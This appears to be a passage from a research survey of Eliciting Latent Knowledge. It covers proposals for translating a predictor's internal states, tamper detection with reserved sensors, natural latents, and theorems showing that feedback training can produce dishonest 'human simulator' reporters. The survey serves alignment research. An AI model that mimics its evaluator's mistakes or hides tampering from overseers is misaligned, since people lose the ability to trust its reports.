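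ELK's overseers can't run that test in the cases that worry them. Demski finds the thought experiment useful because an imagined interpreter can have whatever information the overseers lack. If meaning is correspondence to the world, the interpreter would need every physical fact that the language might refer to. But this interpreter would see reality directly, without describing it in any language, and it is hard to say what that would involve. Formalising it would require choosing a data type for reality, and the resulting theory of meaning would depend on that choice being right.

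Demski replaces the all-knowing interpreter with an ordinary agent, Alice, who tries to judge which of Bob's beliefs are true but can only compare them with her own. To do this, she needs a language that can express both sets of beliefs, which Demski calls a third-person perspective. For example, "left" is first-person language because it depends on which way the speaker faces, and "west" is a third-person replacement for it. Once both agents' beliefs are in the shared language, a belief of Bob's corresponds to one of Alice's if the two are equal.

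ARC connected its two maps through reality. Demski connects them through a shared language instead, so nobody has to describe reality as it is in itself, but Alice may be wrong. One commenter objected that the account covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, not whether Bob's beliefs match the world. Demski concedes in the post that objective truth, independent of any agent, still needs explaining.

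### Two proposals based on cause and effect

For a long time Demski believed that the right kind of correspondence was counterfactual. On this view, a computer model represents a hurricane because changing the air pressure stored for one place affects the rest of the model much as changing the real pressure there would affect the real hurricane. To find where the predictor represents a hurricane, Demski would look for computations whose parts affect one another as the parts of a person's model of a hurricane do. People may be wrong about causes, so he would average the penalty for a mismatch over the causal theories that people consider possible, weighted by their probability.

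This is proposal 1.1, and it fails because models also reason from effects back to causes. Suppose an early camera frame shows an empty pedestal, and the predictor infers that a theft has already happened. Changing the stored frame would change the predictor's belief about the theft, but changing the picture in the real world would not bring the diamond back. Whether a predictor passes also depends on its method of inference. A program that runs a causal Bayes net forwards, choosing each variable after its causes, will pass because it matches the causal order of the world. A program that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly adjusts the variables in light of one another, will fail even if it has the same beliefs.

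Proposal 1.2 is based on the predictor's beliefs about causes rather than on how its computation runs. Besides answering questions, the reporter must now be able to modify the predictor to reason as if some answer had been different. The reporter answers each question separately by examining the predictor, without being told which modifications are in force. Training checks whether its answers, with and without random modifications, fit together in a way that people find plausible.

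Suppose the change is "the diamond is gone" and the next question is whether the alarm is ringing. A good reporter alters whatever represents the diamond in the predictor, lets the predictor compute the consequences, and reads off the state of the alarm. Demski points out that a bad reporter could store the note "diamond gone" somewhere in the predictor and change nothing else. When asked about the alarm, it would retrieve the note and predict what a person would expect if the diamond were gone. This reporter is a human simulator with a stored record of the change, so its answers are as consistent as the person's own beliefs.

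Demski noticed that such a reporter would look suspicious, because it would always read the same place whatever the question, and wondered whether this could repair the proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded Demski a prize for proposing to use the reporter to define causal interventions. The prize meant that ARC thought the proposal dealt with the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, which is a lower standard than solving the problem.

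### Knowledge as tracking the truth

Demski's second approach begins with the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Someone knows that *p* if *p* is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. The last two conditions require the belief to track the truth.

Whether the predictor counts as knowing something can depend on how one reads "would" in Nozick's third condition. Suppose the predictor sees someone push over the first in a row of dominoes and knows that nothing will get in the way. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if "would" refers to what happens when we reach in and hold up the last domino, the predictor has the same evidence as before and still expects the domino to fall, so by the third condition it never knew. Demski avoids this by using conditional probability. In most cases where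 the last domino stays up, nobody pushed the first one or something visible stood in the way, and the predictor would not have expected a fall.

This reading also helps with the perfect screen that was a problem for ARC's seven signs of knowledge. When the diamond really is safe, there is rarely a thief with a screen, so the predictor's internal state can still be good evidence of a theft.

Nobody can check Nozick's first condition from outside, and checking the second is the main difficulty of ELK. The other two together amount to a high correlation between *X* and "the reporter says *X*". Demski argues that this correlation is necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter, but it has to hold after people start using the system, since the human simulator also shows it in the training data.

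Proposal 2.1 turns the idea into a definition of translation. Take a probability distribution P₃ that covers events people can understand and also the predictor's entire computation, including faults in the hardware it runs on. If *t* is the record, or trace, of what the predictor computed on one occasion, the translated answer to a question *X* is

P₃(*X* | *t*).

An illustration with invented numbers shows what this involves. Take 1,000 runs in which the predictor forecasts normal footage. The diamond is safe in 990 of them, and in the other 10 a thief has taken it behind a perfect screen. Going by the footage alone, the chance that the diamond is gone is 1 per cent. Suppose the third-person model expects a certain pattern of activity inside the predictor in 9 of the 10 thefts and in 1 of the 990 safe runs. If that pattern is all we take from the trace, then

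P₃(gone | pattern) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90 per cent.

This calculation doesn't require finding a node for the diamond, or even assuming that one exists. But another third-person model might treat the pattern as a response to dim light and expect it in a tenth of all runs. The pattern would then appear in 1 theft and 99 safe runs, which gives 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Each model gives exactly one answer, so the formula is well defined once a model is chosen, and the question of how to translate becomes the question of which model to choose.

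Demski sees this difficulty. If the predictor uses a different ontology, a good third-person model has to include other ways the world might be built and assign probabilities to human-readable events in each of them. The model must therefore already relate the two ontologies before it can translate between them.

The third-person model also needs the right amount of reasoning power. The trace includes the predictor's inputs, so a model with unlimited reasoning power could deduce things from them that the predictor never worked out, and would then report more than the predictor knows. A model that reasoned too little would miss things the predictor does know. Demski doesn't know how to specify the level in between, but still finds the proposal valuable as a target to approximate, because Demski previously had almost no idea what a valid translation would be.

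### Asking idealised humans

One reader of the post asked what makes one third-person perspective better than another. Demski answered that a good one approximates the way people would endorse thinking about the problem. In Proposal 2.2, he therefore uses P_H, the distribution that would result from perfect inference on the human model, and the answer to each question is P_H(*X* | *t*).

This reporter gives the conclusion an idealised person would draw from the footage and everything that went on inside the predictor, whereas the human simulator uses only the footage. Demski argues that we could not rationally trust any other reporter more than this one. If people would see, after thinking for as long as they liked, that another reporter was more accurate, then P_H already takes that reporter's answers into account. If they would never see it, then from their point of view the other reporter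 is right only by luck. A counterexample would have to be a borderline case, in which the predictor "knows" something but no argument shows that this knowledge tracks the truth.

Demski calls the proposal "a bit absurd", because it comes down to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. If they knew how to do that, there would be no problem to solve. The argument also shows only that people would have no reason to prefer another reporter, not that this reporter's answers are true, and even that conclusion follows almost directly from letting people's own idealised judgement set the standard.

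Ontology mismatch widens the gap. If P_H, like MIRI's AIXI-atomic, contains no hypothesis that fits the new concepts, perfect inference will not produce one. Demski's defence works best if "the human model" includes the ability to invent new concepts, but a fixed Bayes net like the one ARC uses to model humans cannot do this.

### Mathematical questions

Demski wants a reporter that could pass on everything people might want to know, including mathematics. Mathematics is a problem for any account that explains meaning by correspondence to the world. If a mathematical statement is meaningful, and its meaning lies in what would make it true, then something in the world has to correspond to it. That view is Platonism, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that only physical things exist.

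Inferentialism is the alternative view that the meaning of a term depends only on its use. If someone writes "@" where others write "2", and applies all the same rules to it, "@" means two. Demski regards truth-tracking as broadly inferentialist, since what a belief tracks depends on how the person who holds it uses it. For example, if someone concludes "I see a fish" when they see scales and fins, their belief tracks fish.

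The difficulty comes from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any system of axioms that meets some basic conditions has a statement, roughly "I am not provable", that the system can neither prove nor disprove but that appears to be true. If it is true, something other than the rules for using the symbols makes it true. Demski concludes that inferentialists must deny that the statement is true, or give up the idea that meaning lies in truth conditions, or both.

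Proposal 2.1 has its own problem with mathematical knowledge. A theorem is true in every possible world, so a perfect reasoner gives it probability 1 before looking at the trace, and the predictor's state can't be correlated with whether it is true. We can use the formula to learn about a predictor's mathematical knowledge only if P₃ is itself unsure about mathematics.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a different foundation in the comments on *ELK Thought Dump*. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the world by which computations are running and what values they take, and Kosoy proposed this as a natural domain of objective truth. It would give the third-person perspective definite content, but it also assumes a view of what reality is made of, which was Demski's complaint about the all-knowing interpreter. Demski asked whether identifying the running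 computations could replace direct translation. Kosoy replied that one would still need to translate from the formal language of computations into something people understand, probably ordinary language, which would take an additional subsystem. One might then ask why a method good enough for that shouldn't be used directly on the action that the AI is supposed to help choose, and Kosoy was unsure of the answer.

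### A screen in front of the camera

Many of these difficulties come from wanting answers to every question. Two weeks earlier, John Wentworth had proposed a much narrower aim in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022), which was to determine only whether there is a screen in front of the camera. He considers natural-language questions harder than everything else in ELK combined.

Wentworth's main idea is to keep some sensors out of the planner's objective. The planner picks the actions whose forecast footage scores best on the ordinary cameras, so its objective doesn't reward fooling the other sensors. If the predictor forecasts that the two sets of sensors will disagree, somebody has probably tampered with one of them. This check requires no translation because it compares one forecast observation with another.

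Commenters pointed out that a screen far from both cameras may fool the reserved one by accident. They also argued, and Wentworth agreed, that the check becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that keeps redesigning its system until the alarm stops is selecting for tampering that the alarm can't detect.

A deceptive thief is a harder case. If the thief doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, the picture on the screen will lack it, and a comparison with earlier footage will reveal the swap. But a thief who has the real diamond can use it to generate perfect readings. Wentworth notes that the predictor may then never calculate whether the diamond is gone, because the readings will be the same either way. The planned actions still carry information about the theft, so Wentworth expects a solution to be possible in principle. It would extract the predictor's model of the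 world and use it to compute an answer that the predictor had not computed. Even this concrete question therefore depends on whether "latent knowledge" includes what a model implies but hasn't computed. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to its ELK report, has a similar aim.

### Chalmers on attributing beliefs to a system

David Chalmers revived radical interpretation for AI in 2025. While Lewis's interpreter starts from physical facts about Karl, Chalmers proposes to start from computational facts about a network, such as its weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The goal is a "thought log", a running list of what the system believes, wants and considers probable.

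Chalmers divides theories of mental content into two main kinds, which roughly match Demski's proposals. Information theories hold that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, which is close to proposal 2.1. Use theories hold that what a state represents depends on what it goes on to do, and proposal 1.2 tests something similar by changing the predictor and watching the effects. According to Chalmers, information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, while use theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate. It is widely believed that neither kind is enough alone.

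The best evidence in Chalmers's survey combines the two. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. When they changed the activity for one square from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is a convincing case of finding a model's beliefs, but the researchers could train the probes only because they knew what was on the board, and ELK is hard because such knowledge is missing.

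Chalmers also distinguishes between believing, wanting and supposing something, which P₃(*X* | *t*) does not. A system may represent a theft because it believes one has happened, wants one to happen, or is supposing one for the sake of argument. The correlation between its state and actual thefts isn't enough by itself to tell which.

Like Hewitt and colleagues, Chalmers allows that people may need new notation for some of an AI's thoughts. What a thought is about may also depend on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that on a planet where some other substance looked and behaved exactly like water, people's word "water" would refer to that substance, even if everything in their heads were the same as in ours. If Putnam is right, knowing everything about a predictor's internals wouldn't be enough to tell what its states are about. Chalmers thinks descriptions such as "the clear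 liquid around here" are often good enough. A description like that wouldn't work for the SmartVault, because "the thing that looks like a diamond on camera" applies equally well to a fake.

### Meaning as what a symbol is for

Demski has returned to the question of meaning several times since. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski adopts the theory that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't explain why a map is about the territory and not the other way round. Optimisation can, because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory. The theory also allows for badly wrong beliefs. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is still about those surroundings, even though it matches nothing there.

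The theory's implications for a predictor are less clear. Gradient descent optimised the predictor to forecast footage, so one could argue that its internal states are about the diamond only where tracking the diamond improved the forecasts, or that they are only ever about pictures. Demski thinks ELK may not need this notion of meaning, and that the raw information in the predictor's states may matter instead.

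The theory also leaves open whether meaning requires a history of optimisation or only a structure that looks optimised. Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025) considers a man who forms by chance in a swamp, complete with thoughts. If the history is required, his thoughts mean nothing, at least at first. If the structure is enough, they have meaning, but so does "1+1=2" when drifting gas happens to spell it out. Demski sees a reasonable case for each and treats the question as a choice of definition.

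Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, comes closest to a formula for when one agent should accept what another believes. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about *X* if, on learning that Bob gives *X* probability *p*, she would give it probability *p* herself:

P₁(*X* | "P₂(*X*) = *p*") = *p*.

If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice has not, she will take his probability for heads as her own. If Alice represents people and Bob represents the predictor, this is a reasonable condition for trusting a reporter. But the quotation marks in the formula stand for a translation. Bob's belief is at first only a variable in Alice's model of the world, and she has to interpret it as a probability about the coin. A commenter remarked that this seemed to be the hard part, and Demski agreed that the formula needs such a translation but did not say how to find one.

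## When a correct translation exists and whether it is unique

Demski's translation formula gives one answer for a given third-person model, but it doesn't specify which model to use. Training a reporter on labelled examples leaves a similar but simpler choice open.

### Making the labels come out true

A hypothetical predictor has four possible internal states. In *z*₁ the diamond is plainly in the vault, and in *z*₂ the pedestal is plainly empty. In *z*₃ a thief has taken the diamond and put up a perfect picture of it. In *z*₄ the diamond is safe, but a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal. People have labelled only the first two states. A reporter that matches these labels must answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" with yes in *z*₁ and no in *z*₂, but it can give either answer in *z*₃ and *z*₄, so four reporters are possible.

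| Reporter | *z*₁ (labelled yes) | *z*₂ (labelled no) | *z*₃ | *z*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | yes | no | no | yes |
| Human simulator | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Yes" in every new case | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "No" in every new case | yes | no | no | no |

Each further unlabelled state doubles the number of reporters that fit, so 20 of them would allow more than a million.

All four reporters, not just the direct translator, give true answers in the weak sense that logicians call model-theoretic truth, on which a sentence is true relative to an interpretation that assigns a meaning to each of its words. For example, the human simulator's "yes" in *z*₃ is true if "the diamond is in the vault" just means that the predictor is in *z*₁ or *z*₃. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes the teacher's answers true, and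 there are usually many of those. Because model-theoretic truth is so easy to achieve, a guarantee that the reporter's answers are always true under its own interpretation would be of little use.

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have methods for constructing one. A reporter could likewise work out what a person would say and then interpret the predictor's states in a way that makes it true. In ELK, all the corrections come from the human side, whereas someone translating between two human languages gets corrections from speakers of both.

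More labels would eliminate some bad readings. If a reporter took the predictor's representation of eggs to be about diamonds, it would probably make a visible mistake before long. But more labels can't eliminate a reading that follows the teacher's judgement, because it will agree with every label the teacher can give. Matching the structure of the two models helps only up to a point, since a model of the solar system with the names removed could be mistaken for a model of the atom.

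The history of a concept might provide some of the missing evidence. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. Researchers could similarly record, during training, which data gave rise to each of a predictor's concepts. They would need interpretability tools that can follow a concept from its origin through its later changes in training.

Some human words would have more than one good translation even then. In 1763 people used "jade" for what chemists later found to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a predictor distinguishes them and forecasts that a lump of jadeite in a vault will turn into nephrite. If the lump's owners ask whether the jade is still there, "yes" is correct by the usage of 1763. But if they would care specifically about jadeite once they learned the difference, they have lost what they would care about. The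 question would have seemed clear to them, so ARC's restriction to unambiguous questions does not obviously exclude it. A reporter could check its answer under each way people might refine the word and warn them when the answers differ, although somebody would have to decide which refinements to consider.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a related point about scientific theories, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) summarise in *Natural Latents* as the problem that models with identical testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. They add that concepts converge in practice much more than this would suggest. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret, and different networks seem to learn similar representations.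 This is good evidence of convergence for concepts that people can check, but much weaker evidence for states like *z*₃, which they can't check.

### Can easy cases fix a concept?

There is an argument that no automatic method could find the right reporter from a small, narrow set of labels. It starts by assuming that such a method exists. To be safe, the reporter it finds must never answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". To be useful, it must answer "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set. In the table, the direct translator meets both conditions, while the reporter that answers "no" in every new case is safe but useless.

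A safe reporter's new "yes" is certain to be correct, so people can add that case to the labels. They can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and run the method again. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can continue until every case has been answered correctly.

This seems too optimistic. Extending a concept to new cases can involve a value judgement, as the carbon-14 case showed, and the labels were not meant to contain information about values.

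Suppose an operation turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its biochemistry could no longer use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same were done to a diamond. It is hard to see how a reporter could learn from labels on ordinary dogs and diamonds that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond. Either answers to plain factual questions contain a surprising amount of information about human values, or the method cannot exist.

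One reply is that endless improvement need not lead to a reporter that gets everything right. For example, a system that sorts essays by topic could learn in each round to handle essays with one more blank space at the end. It would improve forever without learning anything about difficult essays. Another reply is that repetition cannot create information, so anything the last round establishes must already have followed from the original labels and the method's assumptions. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because they never thought the repeated process would work and wanted to show that the method's guarantees lead to an absurd conclusion. But it is still unclear how much the original labels imply, and the argument is not a proof.

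The reporter could also decline to answer ambiguous questions, and a planner could consider only plans whose results are clear. This is close to what ARC wants from narrow elicitation, and it removes much, but not all, of the need to settle borderline cases. A reporter that declines to call the mirrored dog healthy must still have somehow identified mirroring as a change that matters to dogs.

A simpler argument reaches most of the same conclusion without repetition. If two possible worlds agree on all the labelled cases but differ on a new one, no method that uses only the labels can safely label the new case "yes". One objection is that this would also rule out ordinary learning. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs never prove that the teacher had cats and dogs in mind, yet children and classifiers learn the distinction. They can do so because some concepts are more natural to them than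 others before they see any labels. So the labels may be enough to select a single translation if the human concept is also natural to the predictor.

### When two models must share a variable

John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. It affects people's wants as well as their questions, because both usually depend on latent variables in their models of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything.

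Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when a correspondence must exist. Two agents, again called Alice and Bob, model the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. The theorem uses two conditions.

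- *Mediation*: a latent variable Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if they are independent once Λ is known, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: Λ is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about the molecules in a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates.

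The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed. Each value of Λ therefore allows just one value of Λ′. Less formally, both parts of the world contain the information in Λ′, and any information they share has to pass through Λ.

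Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variables mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂, meaning they fully explain how the two are related. If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's variables determine it and a translation exists.

It is also necessary. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are trivially independent given *X*₁. He could equally use *X*₂. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob has to cover both choices, so Alice must be able to recover her variable from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, and Wentworth and Lorell already require Alice's variable to mediate.

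The theorem also helps with uniqueness. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts of the world, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labelled.

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which is the side that came up more often. She initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, but the median is only approximately redundant, because the batches may disagree when the coin is nearly fair. After seeing one batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's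 median. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

### How far the theorem reaches ELK

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their theorem to the SmartVault. If it were applied there, Alice would be the human and Bob the predictor, because direct translation requires the human's variables to be a function of the predictor's. The theorem is encouraging in one respect, because it does not require the predictor to have a node for the diamond or any other readable structure. If the diamond's location were a natural latent over suitable observations, even a very alien predictor would contain that information in some form, provided its variables accounted for how those observations are related.

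However, the theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, whereas ELK is interesting because the predictor makes better predictions than people do. The agents may disagree about everything else, so one could choose *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be observations that people predict as well as the machine does, such as footage of an ordinary day. But a guarantee about ordinary days does not automatically extend to a plan that no person understands.

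Hidden thefts are a more serious difficulty. If the picture on the thief's screen is perfect, each camera records the same footage whether or not the diamond has been stolen. A person can tell from either camera only that something on the pedestal looks like the diamond, and a fake would look like it too.

The tolerance for small errors does not help, as a calculation with the earlier invented numbers shows. In 1,000 runs with normal footage, a thief has taken the diamond in 10. The uncertainty about whether it is gone is

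−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits,

and neither camera reduces it. A redundancy error of 0.08 bits looks respectable next to the 0.058 bits in the coin example. But the theorem then promises only that the predictor's variables leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the theft, and there were only 0.08 bits to begin with. A predictor with no trace of the theft would satisfy this. Bits measure average uncertainty, and a rare event adds little to the average however much people care about it.

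A real diamond has effects that no camera records, such as its weight on the pedestal. Its location might be a natural latent over these unrecorded parts of the world. For the guarantee to apply, the predictor would have to model the relations among those parts as the person does, and its variables would have to explain those relations. A predictor trained only on footage may not model those parts.

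A translation may still exist when the conditions fail. Naturality is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible predictor, including one that uses early footage as its only latent variable, but a particular predictor may still represent thefts explicitly. Even when a translation exists, the theorem does not show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

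### Linear translation

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a simpler kind of translation. They represent a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a course of events ξ and returns a list of numbers, one for how strongly each human feature is present. A second model, which could be an AI's, has its own list, λ̂(ξ). A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ such that

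Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ.

Each human feature is then a weighted sum of the other model's features. Lang and Forré use a separate function, ε, for the features that a person believes are present after an observation. In ELK's terms, λ gives the direct translator's answers and ε gives the human simulator's. They prove that if Ψ also translates beliefs correctly, the other model can represent any values and any feedback that the person's own model can. In favourable cases, one could then infer the person's values without knowing exactly which concepts the person uses.

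Lang and Forré do not prove that Ψ exists for real systems, but they are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a language model's internal activity to features people can interpret.

Linearity would greatly reduce the number of translations that fit a set of labels, because a linear map is determined by its outputs on enough independent cases. But the cases need to vary in the right way. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code that may contain security vulnerabilities. If the person never notices a vulnerability, the ratings are compatible with values that reward vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which the person notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss another.

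That would help in the vault case if the predictor represented obvious and undetectable tampering with the same feature, because labels on obvious tampering would then also cover the undetectable kind. If it used different features, no label people could give would cover undetectable tampering.

### Honesty with and without shared variables

The shared list of variables that Friedl and colleagues assume lets them define honesty exactly. If the AI has observed *o*, its answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when

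P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every alternative *ŷ*,

where P_A is the probability in the AI's own model. An honest answer is therefore the AI's best guess. It may be false, as when a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. It may also hide a good deal of doubt, since an AI that is 51 per cent sure the diamond is safe answers honestly if it says "safe".

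Their main impossibility theorem has four conditions:

- The training reward depends on whether the AI's answer matches an evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between AIs that behave optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, the method may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so an AI that always pursues the second is optimal in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, this AI repeats it. In the four-state example, training covers *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the evaluator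 makes the mistake in *z*₃.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between optimal AIs by inspecting their internals. But it does show that training on feedback alone can fail to solve ELK even when ELK is well defined. Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, and some further technical conditions hold, then every optimal AI is dishonest.

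They acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make ELK difficult even to define, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model. In their formula, P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) has no value if the AI's model does not contain *Y*. One could replace *Y* with a translation *f*(*z*), but whether an answer is honest would then depend on the choice of *f*. If the four-state predictor assigns *z*₃ a probability of 70 per cent and *z*₄ 30 per cent, its honest answer is "no" under the direct translator's reading and "yes" under the human simulator's.
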